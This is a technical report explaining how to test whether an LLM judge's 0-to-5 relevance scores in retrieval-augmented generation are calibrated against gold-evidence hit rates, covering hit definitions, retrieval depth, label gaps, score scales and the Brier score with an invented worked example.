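# Testing whether an LLM judge's confidence scores match retrieval outcomes

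## What it means for a judge's score to match retrieval outcomes

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents instead of from what it learned in training. A search component, the retriever, compares the user's question (the query) with a stored collection of texts and returns the passages it ranks highest. The language model then uses those passages to write its answer. The retriever may miss relevant passages, as *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a benchmark for the answering half of such systems, points out. Irrelevant passages can make the model's answers worse than they would be with no search at all, according to *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026).

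Many systems check retrieved passages before using them. One way to do this is with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade something. The judge reads the query and the passages and scores how well the passages answer the query, often with a whole number from 0 to 5. Dividing the score by five gives a number from 0 to 1, which can be interpreted as a probability. A 4 would then mean an 80% chance that the passages contain the needed evidence. Testing whether this interpretation is correct requires a set of queries for which someone already knows where the evidence is.

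### What a system does with the score

In *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a small judge model reads the question and the evidence retrieved so far, then decides whether that evidence is enough. If it is not, the judge lists what is missing, and the list shapes the next search. This is meant to prevent the system from answering too early or collecting near-duplicate pages by searching without a clear target. For example, if the question is in which country the director of *Home Alone* was born, a first search may find the director's name, Chris Columbus, but not the country.

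Other designs choose an action by comparing a numerical score with thresholds. Corrective RAG, a 2024 design that *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis* re-implements, uses a small trained model to score each document from −1 to 1. If any document scores above the upper threshold, the system keeps what it retrieved. If all of them score below the lower threshold, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines both sources. For one data set, the original thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99, so the system discarded its documents only when every score was close to −1. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a question-answering system at a scientific facility that scores the draft answer instead of the passages and searches again if the score is below 0.4.

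A low score can also mean that the system should not answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) used a language model to label whether retrieved text was enough to answer from, with 93% accuracy, and used that label to help decide when to abstain. *Your Retriever Already Knows* (Veselý, Průšek and Franc, 2026) was motivated by a search system for the Czech nuclear regulator, where confidentiality rules out commercial models and a wrong answer has real consequences. Its judge looks at images of the retrieved pages and returns a score from 0 to 100, one of several signals tested for deciding whether to answer, abstain or escalate. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes the usual form of escalation, in which the system acts on whatever scores above a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

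Suppose an answer built on good evidence is worth 1 and an answer built on missing evidence is worth −4. If the chance of good evidence is *p*, the average value of answering is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 0.8. This justifies a threshold of 0.8 on the judge's score only if a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of good evidence. A team with plenty of labelled queries can instead try out thresholds and keep the best one, which requires only that the judge rank queries in the right order. Most teams that pick 0.8 because it sounds safe have probably not done this.

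### Gold evidence, depth and hits

Retrieval benchmarks include gold passages, which the benchmark's annotators marked as containing the answer. The retrieval depth, *k*, is the number of top-ranked passages that count. A query's outcome, against which the judge's score is checked, is a hit if at least one gold passage is among the top *k* and a miss otherwise. The base rate is the share of all queries that are hits.

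Whether a query counts as a hit depends on the retrieval depth, *k*. If the only gold passage sits at rank 12, the query is a miss at *k* = 5 and a hit at *k* = 20, even though the retriever and ranking are the same. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026), which defines success in the same way and tests depths from 5 to 50, notes that the criterion gets easier to meet as *k* grows. The base rate therefore depends on the retriever, the collection and the depth. Veselý and colleagues used a stricter criterion, under which a page counts only if it is sufficient by itself. Across their eight document collections, the share of queries with no such page in the top ten ranged from 21.8% for physics to 48.4% for human resources. A judge that gave every query the same score would look much better or much worse on physics than on human resources, depending on the score.

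To check for a match, *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) divided a 0-to-5 judge score by five and compared the result with whether the search had found at least one gold fact.

### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is calibrated when the probability it assigns matches the observed hit rate among the queries given that probability. If about 80% of the queries it scores at 0.8 are hits, it is calibrated at that score, and it is calibrated overall if the same match holds at every score it gives. Calibration is a property of groups of queries, because a single hit or miss can't show that 0.8 was the wrong score.

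Discrimination is how well the scores separate hits from misses, regardless of the scores' absolute values. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen hit has a higher score than a randomly chosen miss, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and scores that rank every hit above every miss give 1.

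Take ten queries, six of them hits, and two judges.

The first judge gives 0.6 to all ten queries. Six of the ten are hits, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its scores cannot separate hits from misses, because any threshold accepts all ten queries or rejects all ten. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same example of a constant 0.6 to show that calibration does not imply discrimination.

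The second judge gives 0.3 to each of the six hits and 0.2 to each of the four misses. It ranks every hit above every miss, so a threshold of 0.25 separates them without error. But its scores are a poor match for the actual hit rates, which are 100% at 0.3 and 0% at 0.2. A system that answers only when the score is above 0.5 would reject all ten queries, including the six hits.

The second judge's scores are easy to correct by replacing 0.3 with 1 and 0.2 with 0. The first judge's scores can't be corrected this way because all ten queries have the same score, and they would still share a single score after any replacement.

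Real judges show the same asymmetry. On the eight collections, Veselý and colleagues applied Platt scaling to their judge's scores, fitting an S-shaped curve that turns scores into probabilities. The expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between stated and observed rates, fell from 0.249 to 0.041. The AUROC stayed at 0.649 because the curve changes the scores but not their order. Failed searches had an average score of 0.771 before scaling and 0.560 afterwards, but successful searches then averaged only 0.047 more. The scaled scores were roughly right for the collection as a whole but were little help in judging any particular query.

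This was one locally run model with one prompt, and it did better on the nuclear regulator's documents. Its AUROC there was 0.832 when a hit meant a sufficient page in the top five. But about a third of those queries were about topics the documents didn't cover, which seems easier to notice. On the answerable queries alone, its AUROC was 0.683.

Alves and Vermeersch found a case in which choosing between two scoring methods by calibration error alone would have meant choosing the much less useful one. They scored answers, not retrieved passages, but the same reasoning applies to retrieval. Their LLM judge had an ECE of 0.07, tied for the lowest of the eight methods they compared, while a small classifier that read the language model's internal state had an ECE of 0.22. But when at least 90% of accepted answers had to be correct, the classifier could accept 85.5% of all answers and the judge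 0.5%. The judge's scores took only 13 distinct values over 10,705 answers and clustered near the base rate, so it came close to the constant judge described above. It was also a model of only 2 billion parameters grading its own work, and a stronger judge might well do better.

Calibration still matters, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) criticizes research with LLM judges for relying on calibrated confidence without verifying it. There is reason to verify it. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models four-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Measured by the squared difference between stated probability and outcome, five did worse than a model would by guessing at random and stating 25% every time.

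### Two uses of one word

Papers on retrieval sometimes conflate calibration with the ability to separate relevant results from irrelevant ones. In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) used LLM judges to estimate the quality of a product search engine at Amazon. Their judge calls a product relevant or irrelevant to a query and states its confidence with one of six phrases, from "About Even" to "Almost Certain". They map the phrase to a number between 0.5 and 1, and subtract that number from 1 if the verdict was "irrelevant". They write that in an ideally calibrated system, relevant pairs score close to 1 and irrelevant pairs close to 0. They conclude that Claude 3 Sonnet has excellent calibration because nearly all relevant pairs score at least 0.5 and most irrelevant ones score at most 0.4.

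This test measures separation rather than calibration. It looks at the scores that relevant and irrelevant pairs receive, whereas calibration concerns how often pairs with a given score are relevant. A judge that gave 0.6 to every relevant pair and 0.4 to every irrelevant one would pass the test, but every pair scored 0.6 would be relevant, so the stated probability would be 40 percentage points too low. If a calibrated judge gives 0.7 to a group of pairs, about three in ten of them will be irrelevant, and the test counts those against the judge. A judge can fully meet both standards only by giving 1 to every relevant pair and 0 to every irrelevant one.

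A "relevant" verdict can never score below 0.5 on this scale, so the finding that nearly all relevant pairs score at least 0.5 is close to a finding that the verdicts were usually correct. This is useful, but it is evidence of accuracy rather than calibration. Confusing the two probably does little harm to the paper's own estimates, since Divekar and Majumder also adjust the scores against human labels, which is recalibration in the ordinary sense.

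Holdcroft and colleagues also treat ranking as calibration. One of their section headings claims that certain signals "Restore Calibration", but the evidence in that section is gains in AUROC, which measures ranking. One of those signals, the gap between the highest and lowest retrieval scores in the list, is not a probability. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) is more careful. It states that it uses "calibration" in a "discriminatory sense", meaning that confidence puts outcomes in the right order, and distinguishes this from the frequency sense, in which stated rates match observed ones. Readers therefore need to check what a paper measured when it uses the word. A threshold of 0.8 depends on the frequency sense, and this report uses only that sense from here on.

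### A running example

The data below are invented, with round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow. A judge has scored the passages retrieved for each of 1,000 queries on a scale from 0 to 5, and the gold evidence shows which queries were hits at some fixed depth. The normalised score is the judge score divided by 5. Each row is one score level, meaning one of the few distinct values the score takes.

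| Judge score | Normalised score | Queries | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 300 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 150 | 45 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 150 | 126 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 200 | 176 | 0.88 |
| All | 0.45 (mean) | 1,000 | 502 | 0.502 |

Calibration is how closely the second column matches the last. A score of 0 is too low, because read as a probability it means no chance of a hit, and one query in five at that level was a hit. Level 1 is too low by half as much. Level 2 is exactly right, level 3 is a little high, and level 4 is a little low. A score of 5 is too high, because read as certainty it was wrong for 24 queries out of 200.

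The last column alone is enough to assess discrimination. The hit rate rises at every step, so the judge orders the levels correctly, but the steps are very uneven. The hit rate rises by 29 percentage points between 3 and 4, but by only four between 4 and 5, although the normalised score rises by 20. A system that treats a 5 as much safer than a 4 is therefore relying on a very small difference in hit rate.

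The gap is smaller in the bottom row, only about five points (a mean score of 0.45 against a base rate of 0.502), because the scores that are too low and the scores that are too high partly cancel. A system that used the scores would still make both kinds of error, searching again for 60 queries whose evidence it already had and answering 24 with full confidence but no gold passage to support the answer.

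## Building the data: which outcome to count and which number to take as the score

Anyone who builds a table like the one above must decide what counts as a hit and which number to take as the score. Both decisions change how well calibrated the judge looks. The judge in the running example looks about five percentage points underconfident overall. If a stricter definition turned 100 of the 502 hits into misses, the base rate would fall to 0.402, below the mean score of 0.45, and the same judge would look about five points overconfident. Any choice that lowers the hit rate shifts the result towards overconfidence, and raising the hit rate does the opposite.

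### One gold passage or all of them

Answering a question may require more than one passage. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent how many days a remote shutter release took to arrive. One record of the user's past conversations gives the order date, February 5, and another gives the arrival date, February 10. A search that finds only the order date counts as a hit under the definition used so far, because it found a gold record, but that record isn't enough to work out the answer. A judge that gave this search a 1 out of 5 would be right about the evidence, but the low score would make the judge look more underconfident.

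On 200 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations, Li and colleagues' retrieval method found at least one gold record for 73.5% of questions and every gold record for 62.0%. A judge with a mean score of 0.68 would look underconfident by the first count and overconfident by the second. Requiring every gold record can be too strict. On the 33 questions that combine several facts, the method found every gold record for only 12.1%, but a language model given the right answer rated the retrieved records sufficient for 30.3%.

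The gap can be much wider on LongMemEval, a similar benchmark. Most of its questions need evidence from several chat sessions, in some cases six, according to *LongMemEval* (2024). The memory system A-Mem retrieved at least one annotated piece of evidence for 82.2% of questions, but the language model rated only 38.0% of its retrieved sets sufficient. Mem0, another memory system, had fewer hits (64.8%) but more sufficient sets (48.0%). A widely cited score of 96.6% on this benchmark requires only one correct session among the top five, a criterion that *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) calls "the most generous variant of recall".

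Some papers report a fraction instead. *MEMOIR* (2026) mainly measures the share of a question's annotated memories that appear in the top five, so finding one of two gives 0.5. This is a sensible way to compare retrievers, but the share isn't an outcome that a probability can predict. A judge score of 0.5, read as a probability, means there is a 50% chance that the evidence is there, not that half of it is there.

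The outcome should match the question in the judge's prompt. If that question is whether the passages support a full answer, the any-passage definition is fair only for questions that need a single passage. For questions that need more than one, it is better to require all the gold passages or to report single-passage and multi-passage questions separately. The running example keeps the any-passage definition, on the assumption that one passage is enough for each of its 1,000 queries.

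### Graded relevance

Annotators often grade passages instead of marking them as gold or not. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) describes the scale from 0 to 3 that assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, used for the 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. Someone must then choose the lowest grade that counts as gold.

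A lower cutoff for relevance produces more hits and makes the judge look more cautious. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) grades documents from 0 to 2 and counts both 1 and 2 as relevant when it reduces the grades to yes or no. A 1 means that the document has some peripheral information but doesn't answer the core of the query. This cutoff may be fine for comparing search engines, but in a calibration test it would make a judge look underconfident for correctly giving low scores to merely related passages. A cutoff at 2 would suit a judge that grades whether the passages answer the query. Where the right cutoff is unclear, computing the table under both takes almost no extra work because it needs no new judge calls.

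### Counting only what the judge read

The outcome must cover exactly the passages that the judge read. Depth, the number of top-ranked passages checked for a hit, is often a setting in the evaluation code. The test program for *FluctlightDB* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, retrieves once and can report success at depths of 5, 8 and 10 from the same run. *MEMOIR* uses the top 15 items in its comparison of systems and the top five in its other experiments. Anyone who joins a file of judge scores to a file of hits can easily use hits from the wrong depth.

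Suppose the judge in the running example read the top five passages for each query, and a query counted as a hit in the original table if a gold passage was among those five. The table below adds a second count, with invented numbers, in which a query is a hit if a gold passage is anywhere in the top 20.

| Judge score | Normalised score | Queries | Hits in top 5 | Hit rate | Hits in top 20 | Hit rate |
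|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 300 | 60 | 0.20 | 120 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 150 | 45 | 0.30 | 75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 150 | 126 | 0.84 | 132 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 200 | 176 | 0.88 | 182 | 0.91 |
| All | 0.45 (mean) | 1,000 | 502 | 0.502 | 629 | 0.629 |

The scores are the same in both counts. Counting to the larger depth adds 127 hits, all from queries whose first gold passage ranks between 6 and 20, outside the judge's input. Overall underconfidence grows from about 5 points to about 18. Level 2 goes from exactly right to 15 points too low, and level 3 changes from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

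A team that recalibrated on the second count would also replace a score of 3 with 0.65, although the five passages its system uses contain the evidence only 55% of the time. The opposite mistake is to have the judge read 20 passages but count hits only in the top five, which makes the judge look overconfident. If it finds the answer at rank 12 and gives a 5, that score is counted as a confident error. The published LoCoMo table, which a later section examines, also has a depth mismatch.

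Even when the value of *k* matches, the judge may not see every passage that is counted. If a prompt length limit makes the software drop the last two of ten passages, only the first eight should count. The unit of text also has to match. *FluctlightDB* counts a success when the right chat session is among the results, which is a looser test than finding the sentence with the answer. A judge that saw only an extract from that session might correctly report that the evidence was missing, even though the retrieval counted as a success. The safest method is to save the exact text and passage identifiers in every judge prompt and compute the hits from that record.

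### Queries with no answer in the collection

Semantic search, which ranks passages by similarity of meaning, always returns its top *k* passages, even when the answer isn't in its index. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives this as the reason systems need a separate check on the evidence. In a calibration test, a query with no answer in the collection therefore counts as a miss at every value of *k*.

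Adding unanswerable queries lowers the hit rate, which makes a judge look more overconfident unless it gives them low scores. Suppose we added 200 such queries to the running example and the judge scored all of them 0. The hit rate at level 0 would fall from 0.20 to 0.12, so the judge would look better calibrated there, even though it would still score the same 60 hits 0.

On LoCoMo, Li and colleagues average over only the questions that have annotated records, but on LongMemEval they keep all 500 questions and count those without annotated evidence as misses. *Drawing on Memory* (2026), which also uses LongMemEval, puts questions about things the user never mentioned in a category of their own. Reporting these questions separately seems best, because a reader can then combine the groups in whatever proportion they occur in a real system.

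The way the benchmark's builders made the unanswerable queries also matters. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension data set, Chen and colleagues tested a crude score, the share of the question's words that appear in the passage. This score picked out the answerable question in 99.3% of pairs when the unanswerable questions were about something unrelated, but in only 57.3% when annotators had written them about the passage itself. Chance is 50%. A judge could therefore do well on the first kind without checking whether the passage contains an answer.

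Some queries only appear to have no answer. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) describes a public competition question that the organisers had classed as unanswerable, but for which 27 competing systems retrieved relevant passages.

### Gold labels that miss valid passages

Annotators can't read a whole collection for every query, so they mark the relevant passages they find, and evaluations usually treat the rest as irrelevant. Two of the four benchmarks that Nelson and colleagues used have about one relevant passage per query, while a third, on COVID-19 research, has more than 1,300. Most of that difference probably comes from how broad the queries are and how many documents the assessors read. *ARHN* (2026) and *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025), both about cleaning the data used to train retrievers, give examples of passages that contain a correct answer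 but are labeled as negatives.

When a judge gives a 5 to a passage that answers the query but isn't labeled relevant, the score counts as a confident error. Missing labels therefore lower the hit rate and make the judge look more overconfident than it is. The effect is probably largest at the high scores, because a good judge gives those scores when it sees an answer.

Kochergin and Konovalov measured how common this is. They ran four retrievers of increasing strength on 858 questions from RECOR, a benchmark of search within a conversation. The share of questions with a gold document in the top five rose from 28% for the weakest retriever to 82% for the strongest. For the searches that found no gold document, they used a language model, phi-4, to judge whether the retrieved documents supported the reference answer. The documents contained the core of the answer in 28% of these apparent misses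 for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest. In one apparent miss, the user asks why glucose meters don't react to other sugars. The retriever returned a passage that explains why, but it counted as irrelevant even though the gold document contained the same passage word for word.

Evidence from three tests suggests that phi-4 was not simply too generous in deciding whether documents contained the answer. The strongest evidence comes from giving the documents to another model, Qwen3-4B, in a test that covered three of the four retrievers. When a search returned no gold documents, Qwen3-4B answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly if phi-4 had found the answer in the results, and 23% to 30% if phi-4 had not. With no documents to read, Qwen3-4B answered 1% correctly. Claude Opus 5.5's blind audit of 250 searches found the same trend, as did a test on MTRAG, a benchmark with human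 annotations, where the share of misses that contained the answer rose from 23% to about 40%. But the labellers agreed only moderately on individual cases, so the trend is more reliable than any one percentage.

How gold labels affect a calibration test depends on how one counts partial support. With the strongest retriever, 18.4% of searches had no gold document, but phi-4 found only 4.9% with no support at all for the answer. A judge that matched phi-4 perfectly, giving 1 to full or partial support and 0 otherwise, would look 13.5 points overconfident against the gold labels. With the weakest retriever, the figures were 71.6% and 45.0%, and the false overconfidence would be almost 27 points. If only full support counts, the overall gap is much smaller, because many searches that found a gold document also lack full support. The errors partly cancel in the base rate, but individual queries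 still get the wrong label. These errors also make scores look worse at separating good searches from bad ones. For one model's sufficiency score, the AUROC was up to 0.19 lower with gold labels than with phi-4's.

In the running example, 24 of the 200 queries with a score of 5 are misses. If half of those had an unmarked passage with the answer, the true hit rate would be 0.94, and the overconfidence at that level would be 6 points instead of 12. A person can read 24 cases in an afternoon, but reading only the misses would bias the result because corrections could only raise the hit rate. Some hits can also be false because the gold passage is wrong or doesn't support the answer. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* describes a question about when professional ice hockey was established, for which the gold passage has 1997 instead of the correct year, 1917. On RECOR, phi-4 found no support for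 the reference answer in 59 of the 858 sets of gold documents. A fair audit therefore takes a random sample of both hits and misses at every score level.

A language model can do the audit more cheaply, but a small one may be too lenient. As a control, Kochergin and Konovalov gave their labelling models documents from a different conversation. Qwen3-14B never marked these documents as containing the answer, but one model with 3 billion parameters did so 31% of the time. The auditing model should also differ from the judge under test, since a judge tends to repeat its own confident errors when it checks them.

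### Where coarse scores come from

Most judge scores take only a few values. The rubric may be short, such as the six grades from 0 to 5. The score may also be the share of yes answers when a judge votes yes or no several times, in which case five votes allow only six values and ten votes allow 11.

Models asked to give their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 use few of the available values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six main models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer questions from three data sets covering general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number. Depending on the model, the three most frequent values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of the responses, and the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 more than two-thirds of the time and was right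 in 79% of those cases. GPT-5.2 favoured 95 and was right on 85% of those answers.

Much of this seems to be a bias towards round numbers. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of responses were still multiples of five. They suggest that models tend to output numbers that were common in their training data, in which case a score of 95 would be only partly an estimate.

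They also added a seventh model and compared five scales by how well confidence separated each model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their measure, a ratio from signal detection theory, is 1 when the confidence scores lose none of the available information. The 0-to-20 scale was best for all seven models, and the 0-to-5 scale was worst. GPT-5.2 had a ratio of 0.84 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.95 on the 0-to-20 scale and 0.92 on the 0-to-100 scale. For Qwen3-30B, the ratios were 0.55, 0.68 and 0.62.

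This is some reason to try a 0-to-20 scale, but a weak reason to abandon an existing 0-to-5 judge. The models were rating their own answers, not retrieved passages. The measure also divides responses into high and low confidence at a normalised score of 0.9 or 0.95. On a 0-to-5 scale, only a 5 exceeds either threshold, so the choice of threshold may explain part of that scale's poor result.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but it compares the range of each scale, not the number of steps, because raters could use fractions on every scale. Six models and 12 graduate students graded 150 items, and the models agreed best with the students on a 0-to-5 scale (0.853, where 1 is perfect agreement), followed by 0 to 100 (0.840) and 0 to 10 (0.805). This agreement also doesn't measure calibration, because the students'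 grades aren't probabilities.

### Dividing by five is a convention

A rubric might define 5 as "clearly and completely supported" and 3 as "partly supported", which are descriptions of the passages. Dividing by five converts these scores to probabilities of 100% and 60%, although the judge output neither. Dai and Wang told their models that 100 meant absolute certainty, so a wrong answer at 100 is a calibration failure. In the running example, the 24 misses at score 5 show that the judge's top grade doesn't guarantee a hit, but only the person who chose the formula treated that grade as a guarantee.

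Dividing the score by five causes the most trouble at the two ends of the scale, where it gives probabilities of 0 and 1. A single hit at score 0 or a single miss at score 5 contradicts the stated probability, and a judge of real searches is unlikely to avoid both. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) asked models for one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and assigned these the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each value is the midpoint of a fifth of the scale, so none is 0 or 1. With six grades, the same method gives 1/12, 3/12 and so on up to 11/12. A score of 5 would then mean about 92%, much closer to the observed 88%, without any change in the judge.

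The convention affects the measured calibration error. Trying several conventions and reporting the one with the smallest error amounts to recalibrating on the test data, so evaluators should choose the convention before they see the results.

A more direct approach is to ask the judge for a probability. Yang and colleagues compared 17 prompts on 11 models. For small models, it helped most to ask for the probability that the answer was correct instead of a confidence score. Large models did best with a longer prompt that also explained what the number should reflect and gave five examples. This prompt reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to about 7 points. Again, the models were rating their own answers. For a retrieval judge, the corresponding question would be how likely the passages are to contain the needed evidence.

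### Finer scores and their costs

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and these probabilities can give a finer score than the written grade. Kochergin and Konovalov told their models to begin each response with "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE" and used the probability of "ANSWERABLE" as the score. For a judge that grades from 0 to 5, the score can be the average of the six grades weighted by their probabilities, which might be 3.7 when the written grade is 4.

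This needs no extra calls, but it requires access to the token probabilities, which many commercial providers restrict, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note. It also works poorly with judges that write out their reasoning before the grade. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, note that several of these methods assume a one-token response. Once a judge has written a page of reasoning that concludes in favour of a 4, the probability of it writing "4" is probably close to 1, even if the case was doubtful. Token probabilities also show the preference for round numbers. Dai and Wang inspected them in two model families and found that, on a scale from 0 to 100, multiples of five held more than 92% of the probability among the leading tokens.

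Repeated sampling needs no special access to the model. The judge grades the same passages several times, with some randomness in its output, and the score is the average grade or the share of yes votes. The computation grows in proportion to the number of samples, and the extra answers may add little information. Nelson and colleagues re-ran GPT-4.1 as a judge with the randomness set to zero, and on three benchmarks it repeated its exact grade 93% to 96% of the time. Radharapu and colleagues found that ten samples with moderate randomness worked best for their judges, but the resulting scores were often no better calibrated than a single stated confidence. For Llama 70B on one set of objective tasks, the ECE was 0.208 using the share of votes and 0.131 using stated confidence.

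Their own method is a linear probe, a simple formula that converts the numbers inside the judge model as it finishes its response into a probability. They trained it on judgments whose correctness they knew, by minimising the Brier score. On the same tasks, the probe's ECE was 0.025, and it used about a tenth of the computation needed for ten samples. However, a probe requires access to the model's internal state and labelled data, in their case thousands of judgments. It can also be poorly calibrated on data unlike its training data. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark not used in training, the probe's probabilities were too low. Its ECE for Llama 70B was 0.067, compared with 0.045 for stated confidence. For a smaller judge fine-tuned for the task, the ECE was 0.190 with the probe and 0.007 with stated confidence. These judges were choosing the better of two responses, so a probe for retrieval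 would need to be trained on hits and misses instead, using the same definition of a hit as the final system.

A separate small model can also do the scoring. Chen and colleagues built one that combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages sufficient as a group. It takes 36.5 milliseconds per question and ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model asked directly. But its output is a sum of standardised signals with no fixed range, so it can't be read as a probability until someone calibrates it.

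A finer score gives you more thresholds to choose from, which helps when 200 queries are tied at the top, but being finer doesn't make it better calibrated. A coarser score is easier to test. In the running example, which has six levels and 1,000 queries, every level has at least 100 cases from which to estimate a hit rate. If the score had hundreds of distinct values, you would have to group them first.

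### Missing scores

Judges sometimes refuse to give a grade, or they return text from which the software can't extract one. Many researchers exclude these cases. Dai and Wang dropped responses in the wrong format, and in the memory study Li and colleagues left out cases in which the sufficiency judgment was uncertain. Yang and colleagues also removed responses that had copied a confidence value from the examples in the prompt, which one small model did often. The share of excluded cases can be large. On MTRAG, Kochergin and Konovalov excluded 13% to 23% of Qwen3-4B's cases because the model had left out the required first line.

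Excluding missing cases is harmless only if they resemble the rest, and often they don't. ffrench-Constant and colleagues argue that exclusion makes models that refuse mostly on hard questions look better than they are. In their benchmark, they replaced every refusal or unreadable response with a randomly chosen answer and gave it a confidence of 25%, the value for a pure guess. The refusals were far from random, since most concerned questions about exact words in well-known books, which models often declined to answer on copyright grounds.

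A retrieval judge has no equivalent of the 25% guess, and the choice of default score can determine the result. Suppose the running example had another 50 queries without a readable score, and 10 of them were hits. If they count as 0, the judge is 20 points underconfident on them. If they count as 0.5, roughly the base rate, it is 30 points overconfident. Leaving them out keeps the table the same, but it no longer describes every query the system receives. The best default is the score that would lead the real system to do what it does when the judge fails. If it searches again, as it would after a score of 0, the default should be 0.

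The software should still store these cases as missing and apply the default later. Some programs record a 0 whenever they can't read a grade, and those zeros are indistinguishable from real ones. A surprisingly high hit rate at level 0, such as the 20% in the running example, is a good reason to check the judge's original responses.

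## The Brier score, level by level

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. For *n* queries with normalised scores *p* and outcomes *y* (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss), the formula is

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A hit scored 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum, and a miss scored 0.8 adds 0.64. Level 4 of the running example has 126 hits and 24 misses, so it adds 126 × 0.04 + 24 × 0.64 = 20.4. The six levels add up to 186.4, and dividing by 1,000 queries gives a Brier score of 0.1864.

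The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern value. You may need to halve scores from older papers before comparing them with modern ones.

### Why the true probability scores best

Brier wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. Suppose the true chance of a hit is *q* and the judge states *p*. The expected squared error is

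*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. The expected score is therefore lowest only when the stated probability equals the true one, which makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that being off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the score on average, whatever the true probability.

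The average absolute difference is not a proper score, although it looks simpler. If the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while stating 1 has an expected error of only 0.30. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) shows that moving the forecast to 0 or 1 improves the expected score under this measure for any true chance except exactly one half. An LLM judge isn't trying to get a better score, but the people who choose its prompt often are, and with absolute error they would tend to pick whichever prompt produced the most 0s and 5s.

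The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is −log of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It is useless for scores divided by five, because a single hit at level 0 makes it infinite, and the running example has 60 such hits. The Brier score is never more than 1 per query, but this limit has a drawback. In Hoessly's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening. A forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.1, and a forecast of 0.25 has 0.1125. Lower is better, so the forecast of 0 ranks first, although a team that discards evidence whenever the judge gives a 0 might well prefer the forecast of 0.25.

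### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The algebra above also works for a whole score level if *q* is the level's observed hit rate. The average squared error at the level is then (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the squared gap between the score and the hit rate, and the second depends on how mixed the hits and misses are. The table shows both terms multiplied by the number of queries.

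| Judge score | Normalised score | Hit rate | Queries | Squared error | From the gap | From the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 300 | 60.00 | 12.00 | 48.00 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 150 | 33.00 | 1.50 | 31.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 100 | 24.00 | 0.00 | 24.00 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 100 | 25.00 | 0.25 | 24.75 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 150 | 20.40 | 0.24 | 20.16 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 200 | 24.00 | 2.88 | 21.12 |
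| All | | 0.502 | 1,000 | 186.40 | 16.87 | 169.53 |

About nine-tenths of the error comes from the mix. Level 2 is perfectly calibrated and still adds 24.

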